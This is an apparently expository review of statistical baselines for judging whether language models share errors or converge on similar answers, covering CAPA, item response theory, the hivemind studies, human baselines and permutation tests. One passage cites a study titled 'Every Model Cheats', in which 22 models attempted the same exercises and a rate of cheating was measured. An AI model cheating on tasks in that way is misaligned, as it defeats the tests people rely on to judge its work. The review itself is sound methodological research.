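For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3% of them. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.097/0.347 = 0.28. Using probabilities also avoids treating a model that is 51% sure of an answer as the opposite of one that is 49% sure.

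Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores, so their mistakes were more alike.

CAPA corrects for average accuracy but not for differences between questions. The two independent models from the start of this section fail on 90% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones. If they choose uniformly among three wrong options when they fail, they agree on 28% of the hard questions and 81.3% of the easy ones, or 54.7% overall. The baseline is 33.3%, so CAPA is 0.32 even though the models are independent.

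Goel and colleagues considered whether question difficulty could account for the trend they report, in which models become more alike as they become more capable. They found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. This supports the trend, but it is weaker support for the level of the CAPA scores, since differences in difficulty between questions could raise the scores of weak and strong models alike.

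### Baselines estimated from the other models

An analyst with no outside measure of a question's difficulty can estimate it from the other models' results. For each pair of models, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, define a question's difficulty d as the share of the other models that get it wrong. Leaving out the pair prevents its own failures from making the question look hard. They then use logistic regression to estimate p_i(d), the probability that model i fails a question of difficulty d. If two models fail independently at a given difficulty, both fail with probability p_i(d) × p_j(d). The excess is the average difference between the actual joint failures and this product. Their index gives extra weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising.

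They use a similar method for shared wrong answers. If n of the other models got a question wrong, and n_k of them chose wrong option k, the estimated popularity of that option is

π_k = (n_k + 1) / (n + K − 1)

If π_k is the probability that a model that errs picks wrong option k, two independent models that both err should pick the same wrong option with probability Σ_k π_k². Adding one to each option's count keeps an option that was never chosen from having zero probability.

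Kuai and colleagues tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 questions in biology and psychology. The pair with the highest excess on both measures was Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Some pairs from different developers also chose the same wrong options significantly more often than the baseline predicts, after correction for testing many pairs. These include Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet with GPT-5.

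The excess for wrong answers may be too high, because adding one to each wrong option's count changes the estimates a lot when few models fail. Suppose only five of the other models get a ten-option question wrong, and all five choose the same wrong option. The formula gives that option a popularity of 6/14, or 43%, and predicts that two more models that get the question wrong will choose the same option only 22% of the time. Since all five models agreed, the true figure is probably much higher. The error is largest on easy questions with one tempting wrong option, where matching answers also look most suspicious.

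Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the popularity of wrong answers without this adjustment. They ran 38 models five times on each question of ten benchmarks. For a given pair, suppose the other models produced B wrong answers to a question, and b(a) of them were answer a. The probability that two of these wrong answers, drawn at random, are the same is

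h = Σ_a b(a)(b(a) − 1) / (B(B − 1))

If ten wrong answers were split 7, 2 and 1 between three options, h would be 44/90 = 49%, compared with 33% under uniform guessing. The expected rate of shared wrong answers, among the cases where at least one model of the pair is wrong, is then

expected rate = p_i p_j / (p_i + p_j − p_i p_j) × (average of h over questions)

where p_i and p_j are now error rates. The fraction is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is.

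Tieman and Markou found that the wrong answers of two different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as expected from uniform guessing. CAPA's scores were therefore higher than those from their own baseline. Yet on the eight benchmarks where they could compare the two measures, both ranked the pairs of models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00. Changing the baseline may therefore greatly weaken a claim about how alike models are in general without undermining a claim that some pairs are more alike than others.

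| Study | Agreement expected by chance | What can still produce an excess without a link between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1/(K − 1), when both are wrong | Tempting wrong options |
| Goel and colleagues | Product of accuracies, plus uniform wrong guesses | Varied difficulty, tempting wrong options |
| Kuai and colleagues, joint failure | p_i(d) × p_j(d) | Errors in the estimate of difficulty |
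| Kuai and colleagues, same wrong option | Σ π_k², when both are wrong | Too little weight on tempting options when few models fail |
| Tieman and Markou | Both wrong at their average rates, times h | Varied difficulty |

Tieman and Markou's baseline gives each model one error rate for all the questions in a benchmark, so the excess over that baseline still includes the effect of some questions being harder than others.

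A more basic limit of a baseline estimated from the other models is that it treats whatever the whole panel shares as expected. If all 38 models had learned the same false fact and gave the same wrong answer to a question about it, h would be 100% for that question and no pair would show excess agreement in its choice of wrong answer. Such baselines are suited to testing whether two models are unusually alike for their panel, but not to testing whether many models share a quirk, because they can remove the agreement that the claim is about.

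One test of a baseline is whether the excess over it predicts anything else. Kuai and colleagues used three models as judges of other models' answers, and measured how often each judge wrongly approved a given model's answers. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.51 with their joint-failure index, but only 0.06 with the plain correlation between the models' errors. Without the index's extra weight on easy questions, the excess had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the rate. Three judges provide only modest evidence, but the result suggests that the index measures something beyond the difficulty of the questions.

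### A ladder of null models

Jo and colleagues generalise the problem with a series of null models, each of which contains the one before as a special case. A simple one might give each AI model its own accuracy, the next might add the difficulty of each question, and another might add separate abilities for mathematics and reading. Every null model assumes that the AI models' answers are independent once these hidden quantities are known. A richer null model can fit the data at least as well as a simpler one, so the unexplained part can only shrink or stay the same.

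Jo and colleagues prove that a null model of this kind, given enough question types, can exactly reproduce any pattern of right and wrong answers, which leaves no agreement to explain. With two models, each question has one of four outcomes: both right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right. The proof sorts the questions into four types by outcome and sets each model's probability of success on each type to 0 or 1. The type then determines both answers, so they are independent given the type. This works even for two identical copies of the same model. With m models, the construction needs at most 2^m types.

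To see what happens lower down, Jo and colleagues used item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for analysing exams. IRT estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In their version,

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i sets how easy the question is, and a_i sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose two models have abilities of 1 and 0. They take a test with equal numbers of questions with d = −1 and d = 1, all with a = 1. The stronger model gets 50% of the hard questions and 98% of the easy ones right, while the weaker model gets 16% of the hard questions and 84% of the easy ones right. Both models are right on the same question 45% of the time, but multiplying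 their overall accuracies gives only 37%.

Jo and colleagues fitted this model to 72 LLMs on HELM and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They treated each answer option as a separate item to account for which wrong options the LLMs chose. For each pair of LLMs, they then measured the correlation between the parts of their results that the fit didn't explain. Most pairs were positively correlated under the baselines of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, and under an IRT model in which every item had the same difficulty. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results were much the same when they treated each question as one item. Adding more dimensions of ability moved the remaining correlations closer to zero.

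In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues found that similar models can appear unrelated when they are compared only with one another, so earlier studies had not necessarily mistaken hard questions for similar models. They trained 57 models to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should make similar errors. When the panel contained only random forests, they hardly seemed correlated. The correlation appeared as Jo and colleagues added logistic regressions, neural networks and finally 25 artificial models with independent errors. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM appeared unrelated when analysed on their own and more alike as models from other developers were added.

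IRT estimates a question's difficulty from the panel's own answers. If every model in the panel makes the same mistake, the question looks very hard, and if every model avoids it, the question looks very easy. When the panel also includes models of a different kind that don't find the question hard, the analysis can no longer attribute the agreement to difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that the estimates become less stable as the models or questions become more alike, because many combinations of ability and difficulty then fit the data about equally well.

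Jo and colleagues also fitted two dimensions of ability. On HELM, the models fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. This could mean that the models are independent apart from ability and difficulty, or that the panel is too uniform to reveal anything else, and they do not choose between these explanations. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched the models' origins, but not accuracy or subject. They conclude that some excess agreement on this leaderboard is real.

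Excess agreement can also remain after accounting for question difficulty but depend on very few models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tests 24 models against two IRT null models. One allows questions to differ only in difficulty, and the other also lets them differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. For one measure of success, the excess was significant under both, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041, but it depended on two pairs of closely related models, one from the Phi family and one from the Llama family. Removing one model from each pair weakened the result more than removing any two of the other models, across all 190 combinations. The data therefore support a claim about these two pairs much better than a claim about all 24 models.

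### What the null model may explain

The theorem shows that a flexible enough null model can account for any excess agreement, so a claim that models agree "more than chance" needs to state which sources of agreement count as chance. This doesn't make such claims arbitrary. A null model with a separate type of question for every pattern of answers would fit any data, so its fit is no evidence that the models are independent.

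Jo and colleagues recommend making this choice from theory rather than from the data, and asking what variation the null model should be allowed to explain away. The answer often follows from the purpose of the study. Consider four questions about speech recognition:

| Question | Suitable null model |
|---|---|
| If a company buys three systems as backups for one another, how often will all three fail? | Independence at each system's own error rate |
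| Do the systems share a flaw, apart from struggling with noisy recordings? | Independence given a measure of noise that doesn't depend on the systems |
| Are two of the systems unusually alike? | A baseline estimated from the other systems |
| Do all current systems share a weakness that people do not have? | Independence given difficulty for people |

The whole gap between 2.7% and 12.9% on DIGIT matters for the backup question, but it isn't enough to support a claim of a shared flaw, because noisy recordings may have caused much of it.

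Toups and colleagues' objection that difficulty depends on the observer still applies, since difficulty for people is not a neutral measure. But using it makes the comparison explicit. "Models fail together on recordings that people find easy" is a definite claim, and more informative than "models fail together more than they should".

Some ambiguity remains even after the analyst has fixed the question. Suppose most models answer a test item with a popular myth because their training data repeats it. One analyst may call the item hard, and another may say the models share a false belief. Both descriptions give the same difficulty parameter in an IRT model, and more answers to the same item from similar models will not distinguish them. Rewording the item, putting it to people, or testing a model trained on different text might distinguish them.

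Jo and colleagues therefore advise analysts to repeat the test under several reasonable null models and investigate any disagreement. If the excess appears under all of them, the claim is fairly secure. If it appears under one defensible null model but not another, as on HELM, the data have not settled the question, and the analyst should report both results. One dataset may therefore not be enough to reach a conclusion, but these checks leave the analyst much less freedom than the word "subjective" may suggest.

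### One sample of prompts for the whole panel

The models in a panel are usually all tested on the same sample of prompts. In *Every Model Cheats*, for example, all 22 models attempted the same 23 exercises. If a sample happens to contain unusually tempting prompts, the measured rate rises for every model. A correct null model for each item does not solve this problem.

Suppose a researcher draws 50 medical and 50 legal questions and finds that all 12 models in a panel make more errors on the medical ones. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to do worse on either set, the probability that all 12 would do worse on the medical questions would be 1/2^12, or one in 4,096. This is the p-value of a one-sided sign test, and it looks like very strong evidence that models are worse at medicine than at law.

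But the researcher may have happened to draw a hard set of medical questions. If the two subjects are equally hard in general, and every model has an error rate of about 15% on half of the questions in each subject and about 85% on the other half, then the random choice of questions accounts for roughly half of the variance in each model's result. All 12 models share this part of the variance. The other half comes from the models' own random errors.

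In this case the probability that all 12 models do worse on the medical questions is about 1/13. Each model's difference behaves like its own random number minus a random number of the same typical size that is shared by all the models. All 12 differences are positive only if the shared number is the smallest of the 13, and each of the 13 is equally likely to be the smallest. The sign test therefore overstates the evidence by a factor of about 300.

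The difference between the two subjects, averaged over the 12 models, has a standard error of about 7.4 percentage points. A formula that treats the models as independent would give 2.9. Adding models would barely reduce the 7.4-point standard error. Even with an unlimited number of models it would be 7.1 points, because the sample of questions would be the same. Asking the original 12 models four times as many questions would cut it to 3.7.

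Asking the same questions under two conditions, such as with and without a warning, removes much of this shared luck, since a hard question is hard in both. Some remains because the warning may work on some questions and backfire on others, so a sample with too many of either kind will shift every model's result in the same direction.

The analysis therefore has to treat the questions as a sample too. The researcher can redraw the questions many times at random with replacement, each time using the same redrawn set for every model and recomputing the result. The spread of the results then includes the variation due to the choice of questions. Repeating the study on new questions is a more convincing check.

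This affects how much weight a unanimous result deserves. *Consistency Without Alignment* reports that models' answers depended on the items, and not only on the models' preferences for particular options, in all 21 combinations of seven models and three scoring rules. If these were independent tests, the chance of all 21 succeeding under the null hypothesis would be about one in two million. But all 21 use the same 125 items, and each model appears three times. The finding may well be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than 21 independent successes would be.

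Tieman and Markou come closer to independent tests. They ask whether pairs of models that write in structurally different ways share fewer wrong answers. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so they resample models rather than pairs to estimate the uncertainty. They also treat each of the ten benchmarks as a separate test on new questions. The association was in the expected direction on all ten, with a mean partial correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), but the individual intervals excluded zero on only four. Agreement across ten benchmarks is much better evidence than 703 pairs on one benchmark would be. The ten tests are still not fully independent, because they all use the same 38 models and the same measure of how differently those models write, which comes from a single set of 100 prompts.

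## Baselines for free-text answers

Baselines such as 1/(K − 1) need a fixed list of possible answers. A request for a slogan or a story has no such list, and two answers rarely match word for word, so researchers usually score their similarity on a continuous scale. Two answers to the same prompt will score fairly high even when their ideas are quite different, because they share a subject, a language and often a format. If the chance baseline doesn't account for this, any group of writers who follow instructions will seem to think alike.

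Most studies compute the scores from embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = Σ_k x_k y_k / √(Σ_k x_k² × Σ_k y_k²)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The meaning of a score of 0.8 depends on the embedding model and the kind of text, so a researcher can interpret it only by comparing it with the scores of other pairs, not by reading it as 80% shared content.

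### Answers to unrelated prompts

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that LLMs give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. They gathered about 26,000 such requests that people had sent to chatbots and put 100 of them to more than 70 LLMs. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness in word choice. They scored the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and report 25 of the models in detail.

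In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some also shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to describe a collection of iPhone cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole pool, so the two answers in nearly every pair were to different requests. These pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated this comparison on the original answers of 43 of the models and found a median score of about 0.11, with about one pair in 2,000 above 0.8.

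A baseline that pairs answers to different prompts might compare a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that if they keep to the subject, whether people or models wrote them. The comparison therefore shows that the answers depend on the prompt, but it can't show that the models have converged.

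### Different ideas in answer to the same prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief. These answers still share everything the prompt imposes.

They identified such pairs in two ways. On 50 prompts, they clustered the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different clusters. On 15 prompts, they had an LLM, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers per prompt and label each with one core idea, without using the embeddings.

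| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to the LLM | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, as published by Jiang and colleagues | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

The last row comes from a test of min-p, a method of choosing words designed to increase diversity. The original pairs exceed 0.8 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

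The number of clusters or ideas affects this baseline. If the labels are too fine, some pairs that share an idea will count as different, which raises the baseline. The clustering algorithm gave unusable results on 34 of the 50 prompts, so for those the researchers used a second algorithm and fixed the number of clusters at five. The median stayed between 0.715 and 0.728 when they used three or eight instead, and the LLM's labels gave a similar median, so the result doesn't depend much on this choice.

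The factor of two to three is weaker evidence about different models than it seems. The 61.2% describes answers from the same model, whereas the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. The 61.2% may also be a share of prompts rather than pairs, because the charts in Jiang and colleagues' paper count prompts by the average similarity of their answers. For answers from different models, the original averages range from 0.71 to 0.82. The highest is at most 0.12 above the different-idea medians, and the lowest is barely above them. This comparison is rough because the prompts and models were not all the same.

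Some excess over this baseline is also almost inevitable, because its pairs are chosen to have different ideas, whereas real writers sometimes have the same one. Suppose that 60% of pairs with the same idea and 20% of pairs with different ideas score above 0.8. If half of all pairs share an idea, 40% will score above 0.8, twice the baseline rate. That happens when about 70% of the writers choose the same idea, which people might also do on some prompts. The different-idea baseline therefore helps to interpret a similarity score, but it can't be used to predict how often independent writers would have the same idea.

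Using a single threshold for all prompts is also a problem, because the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across the 15 prompts that the LLM labelled. A score of 0.8 can be ordinary on one prompt but unusually high on another, so scores should be compared within each prompt. Even then, similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers share an idea. A pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

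The baseline may also hide some real convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on answers from models, so if all models write in a similar style, the baseline includes that style. On unrelated prompts, style made almost no difference. The median was 0.111 for pairs from the same model and 0.109 for pairs from different models. Style could still matter when the answers are about the same subject, and measuring how much would require human answers to the same prompts.

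### The river and the weaver

The best-known example in Jiang and colleagues' paper is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and originally wrote that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Such a plot shows only the two directions in which the vectors vary most. For the answers of the 43 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues, these two directions accounted for only 18% to 19% of the variation, so answers that look close together in the plot may be far apart in the directions it leaves out. The number of clusters also depended heavily on the method. Three algorithms found 42, five and four clusters in the same answers, and some of the coarser settings gave exactly two.

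A more direct method is to label what each answer compares time to. Claude Fable 5 found a river in 90.2% of the 43 models' answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. An answer could contain more than one comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models. Of the 617 that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river and 3.9% a weaver.

The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but the answers are more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. If q_k is the share of metaphor k, the effective number of metaphors is

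exp(−Σ_k q_k ln q_k)

This gives 2 for two equally common metaphors. For the 617 answers it gives 1.86, because one metaphor dominates and several others are rare.

How much models agree also depends on the topic. Schaeffer and colleagues compared time with 11 other topics chosen in advance. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the labelled answers about time, but 24% or less on each of five other topics, including nature, food and hope. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics, so they are a poor guide to how much models agree in general.

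### Models among the 50 most similar answers

To measure how much different models' answers overlap, Jiang and colleagues also counted how many models wrote the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each prompt. If each model gave a distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. The average was about eight models, which they took as a sign of strong similarity between models.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the opposite extreme, in which an answer carries no trace of the model that wrote it. The 50 answers are then equivalent to a random draw from the 1,250. Each model wrote 50 of these answers and the other models wrote 1,200, so the probability that the draw contains nothing from a given model is

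(1200/1250) × (1199/1249) × … × (1151/1201) ≈ 0.125

Each of the 25 models therefore appears with probability 0.875, and the expected number of models is 25 × 0.875 = 21.9.

They call this figure a rough guide, because the most similar answers are not a random sample. But it would be exact if all 25 models drew their answers independently from one common distribution, because the selection uses only the texts, which would then contain no information about which model wrote them.

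The observed eight is far from both extremes, so the models are not interchangeable, but they also do not each have a separate range of answers. Deciding whether eight is high would require the count for 25 writers known to be diverse, an experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues leave to future work. The count also does not show how evenly the models contribute. Eight models could mean about six answers from each, or 43 from one model and one from each of the other seven.

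### Changes to the original paper

Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper. The caption that described two clusters now refers to two prominent regions in a two-dimensional projection, although the main text still mentions "two primary visual clusters". They now describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". They also first concluded that the remedy had to come from model training, but now present training as one part of a broader solution.

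With the second change, the revised paper in effect accepts that unrelated prompts are not a suitable baseline. It keeps the measurements and the conclusion that the hivemind effect exists. It does not cite Schaeffer and colleagues, so it isn't clear whether the changes are a response to them.

### One-word answers and word frequency

Parikh's One-Word Census avoids similarity scores by asking for a single word. It put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models, usually eight times each. Once plurals and spelling variants are merged, two answers either match or don't, so there is no threshold to choose.

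Across the 96 categories, the most common answer in each category made up 63% of responses on average. In 28 categories, it made up at least 80%. "Oak" made up 95% of the responses for trees. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Exact matching still needs a baseline, because some categories have an obvious answer. "Sahara" made up 99% of the deserts, and people might agree almost as much. One simple explanation for the agreement is that models name common words. Parikh tests this with a null model that draws answers in proportion to how often they occur in large collections of text. The candidates are all the words that any model gave in that category. If word w has frequency f_w, its probability is

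P(w) = f_w / Σ_v f_v

Under this null model, the models' favourite answers would average a 12% share, compared with the observed 63%. Limiting the candidates to words that the models gave raises the expected share, which biases the test towards the frequency explanation.

The 12% is the predicted share of the AI models' most common answer. The null model's top word is often a different one, with a larger share. "Potato", for example, is about three times as common in text as "carrot", yet "carrot" made up 92% of the AI models' vegetables and "potato" four of 828 answers. The test therefore shows that word frequency does not explain which answer is most common, but it does not directly compare how concentrated the AI models' answers are with how concentrated the null model's are.

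The models' favourite was the most frequent candidate in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Frequency still has some influence, since the rank correlation between a word's frequency and the number of times models gave it averaged 0.30.

Rejecting this null model rules out only one explanation for the shared answers. Models may favour typical examples of a category, as people do, and a typical example is not necessarily a common word.

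The one-word format also affects some answers. When Parikh repeated the prompts without it, the share of "oak" hardly changed, but the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, perhaps because "Picasso" is easier to give as one word.

### People as the baseline

The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so models that favour it may simply reflect what people write. The hivemind study included people's ratings but not answers written by people, so it did not measure how often people choose the same metaphor. In its announcement of an award for the paper, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggested that ten people might write ten unique metaphors about time. But if 30% of people chose a river, at least two people in a group of ten would do so 85% of the time.

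Parikh compares the models with published data from a psychology study of US undergraduates around 2004. The students listed as many members of a category as they could, and Parikh uses each student's first word. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 shared categories.

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer | 69% | 36% |
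| Average number of answers with a share above 5% | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Share of "oak" among trees | 95% | 31% |
| Share of "orange" among fruits | 0.4% | 14% |
| Share of the United States among countries | 0.2% | 66% |

One of the two exceptions, occupations, is practically a tie. The other is countries, where two thirds of the students named their own country. They agreed because they all lived in the same place, so a human baseline depends on which people are asked. Parikh expects a more diverse group to give more varied answers, which would widen the gap between models and people.

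Eight answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from eight people, so Parikh also counts only each model's most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer then has an average share of 75% among models and 34% among people. But this exaggerates the models' agreement, because a model that answers "oak" five times out of eight counts as if it always did. Choosing one of each model's answers at random would be closer to asking each person once. On average, that gives the same share as pooling all the answers if every model gives the same number of answers, so the pooled comparison, 69% with 36%, is fairer.

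The students wrote lists but the models gave one word, and the 20 shared categories have more obvious favourites than most of the 96. Parikh therefore doesn't call the comparison a matched experiment. The gap is wide and consistent enough that the models probably are more concentrated than these students, but its exact size means little. Parikh uses other null models to test the separate question of whether particular pairs or families of models share rare answers.

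Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, provide a human baseline for longer answers. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a public dataset for which volunteers wrote chatbot-style replies. Each prompt has about three replies by different people. The researchers gave the same prompts to 23 open-weight models, 50 times each, and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

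| Source of two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people | 0.657 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| The same model | 0.857 |

A claim about many models depends on the first two rows, which give an excess of 0.093 (95% interval 0.078 to 0.108) over human answers to the same prompts. If unrelated answers score about 0.11 here too, using them as the baseline would have given an excess of about 0.64, so using human answers instead removes about 85% of the excess.

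Different models resembled one another more than people resembled one another in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models, whose replies in languages other than English were often incoherent. Incoherent text lowers the similarity score without adding ideas, so a low score does not always indicate diversity.

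Length could account for part of the excess. The models' replies were about four times as long as the human ones, and longer replies may overlap more because they cover more of the same points. When Davey and colleagues cut every reply to its first 500 characters, the excess for answers from the same model barely changed. They didn't repeat this check for answers from different models, which is the comparison that matters here. For five of the Qwen models, they also scored the reasoning each model wrote before its answer, and the human replies contain nothing equivalent. These models probably resemble one another more than people do, but we don't know how much of the 0.093 comes from ideas, style or length.

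Human answers scored 0.657 on average, even though some of them must have shared an idea. Model answers in the different-idea baseline scored higher, with medians of 0.70 to 0.72. A common style may make models' answers look more alike even when their ideas differ, but this comparison is only weak evidence of that because the humans and models answered different prompts.

| Baseline | What an excess supports | What else could explain it |
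|---|---|---|
| Answers to unrelated prompts | Answers depend on the prompt | Shared subject, language and format |
| Different ideas for the same prompt | Some answers share more than the prompt imposes | Ideas that people also favour |
| Words drawn by frequency | Frequency alone does not determine the favourite | Typical examples that people also name first |
| People answering the same prompt | Models agree more than these people do | Differences in instructions, length or background |

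Agreement among people's answers is the natural baseline for the concern behind the hivemind study, that human expression will become more uniform as people rely on models. This baseline is less useful for explaining why models agree. Models could agree more than people do because they learned from the same text, because developers trained one model on another's output, or because each model separately learned to give the most typical answer.

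A human baseline also requires giving people and models the same wording. "Diamond" made up 30% of the models' answers when Parikh asked for a gemstone, but 88% when the prompt asked for "a precious stone", as in the psychology study. Giving people one wording and models the other could create or hide a gap of nearly 60 percentage points. For the six categories whose wording differed, Parikh therefore retested 44 of the models with the psychology study's exact wording.

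New human answers are now hard to collect, because people may use an LLM to write them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that most of the submissions came from LLMs. If a fraction c of the supposedly human answers come from models, a true human share H for the models' favourite answer will appear as

(1 − c) × H + c × M

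where M is the models' share. With H = 36%, M = 69% and c = 0.5, the human share would appear to be 52.5%, and half of the real gap would disappear.

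## Permutation tests and what they hold fixed

Many baselines need a number that the analyst has to estimate or collect separately, such as a noise rate, the popularity of a wrong option or answers from people. A permutation test builds its baseline from the study's own table, by comparing the table with shuffled copies that keep some of its features and scramble the rest. The procedure has four steps:

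1. Choose a statistic that would be high if the claim were true, such as the number of models flagged for a behaviour.
2. Shuffle the entries that would be interchangeable if the null model were true.
3. Recompute the statistic on the shuffled table, and repeat until there are B shuffles.
4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is

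p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding one to both b and B counts the real table as one of the shuffles. Under the null model, the real table is one more draw from the same source as the B shuffled tables, so its statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. The probability that it ranks in the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Using b/B instead is a mistake, which *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) found in much genetics software. With 20 shuffles and a 5% significance level, b/B rejects a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and none of the genes has an effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for the number of tests will remove them.

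*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original in the relevant way. If the analyst draws shuffles independently, so some may repeat, the formula gives a slightly high p-value, which does not increase the risk of a false positive.

### A table worked by hand

Suppose a laboratory tests four models for four behaviours and gets these flags:

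| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

All four models have a flag for behaviour a, and Models 1 and 2 share three behaviours. Whether either pattern is surprising depends on which entries are exchangeable, meaning that every rearrangement of them is equally probable under the null model.

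One option is to shuffle within each model. Each model keeps its number of flags, but the flags can fall on any of the behaviours. Models 1, 2 and 4 each have four possible rows and Model 3 has six, which makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 384 tables. The analyst can list all of them, including the real one, so there is no need to draw shuffles at random. All four models have behaviour a in 27 of the tables, so p = 27/384 = 0.07. Models 1 and 2 share three behaviours in 96 of them, so p = 0.25 for that pattern.

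The analyst can also shuffle the flags within each behaviour, so that each behaviour keeps its number of flags but they can fall on any model. This allows 1 × 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 tables. Behaviour a has four flags in all of them, so p = 1. Models 1 and 2 share three behaviours in only four of the tables, so p = 0.03.

The most restrictive option is to keep both sets of totals, which the analyst can do by swapping. A swap takes two models that each have a behaviour the other lacks, and exchanges those behaviours. For example, Model 1 has c but not d, and Model 3 has d but not c. If Model 1 trades its c for Model 3's d, the table changes but its totals don't. Repeated swaps can reach only five different tables, including the original, and Models 1 and 2 share three behaviours in one of them, so p = 0.20.

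| Shuffle | Possible tables | p for "all four models have a" | p for "Models 1 and 2 share three behaviours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each model | 384 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Within each behaviour | 144 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Swaps that keep both totals | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

The 0.03 is misleading as evidence of a special link between Models 1 and 2. Those two models have six of the nine flags, so they would share many even if their flags were otherwise unrelated. Shuffling within behaviours doesn't account for this because it spreads the flags evenly over the models, whereas swaps keep each model's total fixed. However, 0.20 is also the lowest p-value that a test based on these five tables can give. A million random swaps would not lower it, because they would only revisit the same five tables.

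### What each shuffle can test

A permutation test cannot test a feature that the shuffle holds fixed, because that feature has the same value in the real table and every shuffled one, so p is always 1. If the shuffle keeps each behaviour's total, for example, the test cannot show whether a behaviour is widespread.

Because they keep those totals fixed, these tests also can't show whether the models share more behaviours on average than they would by chance. A behaviour with S_j flags is shared by S_j(S_j − 1)/2 pairs of models, so the total amount of sharing, summed over behaviours, depends only on the behaviours' totals. In the small table it is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 8, and it stays at 8 however the analyst shuffles within behaviours or swaps. Only the distribution of the sharing across pairs can change, so the tests can only address which models go together.

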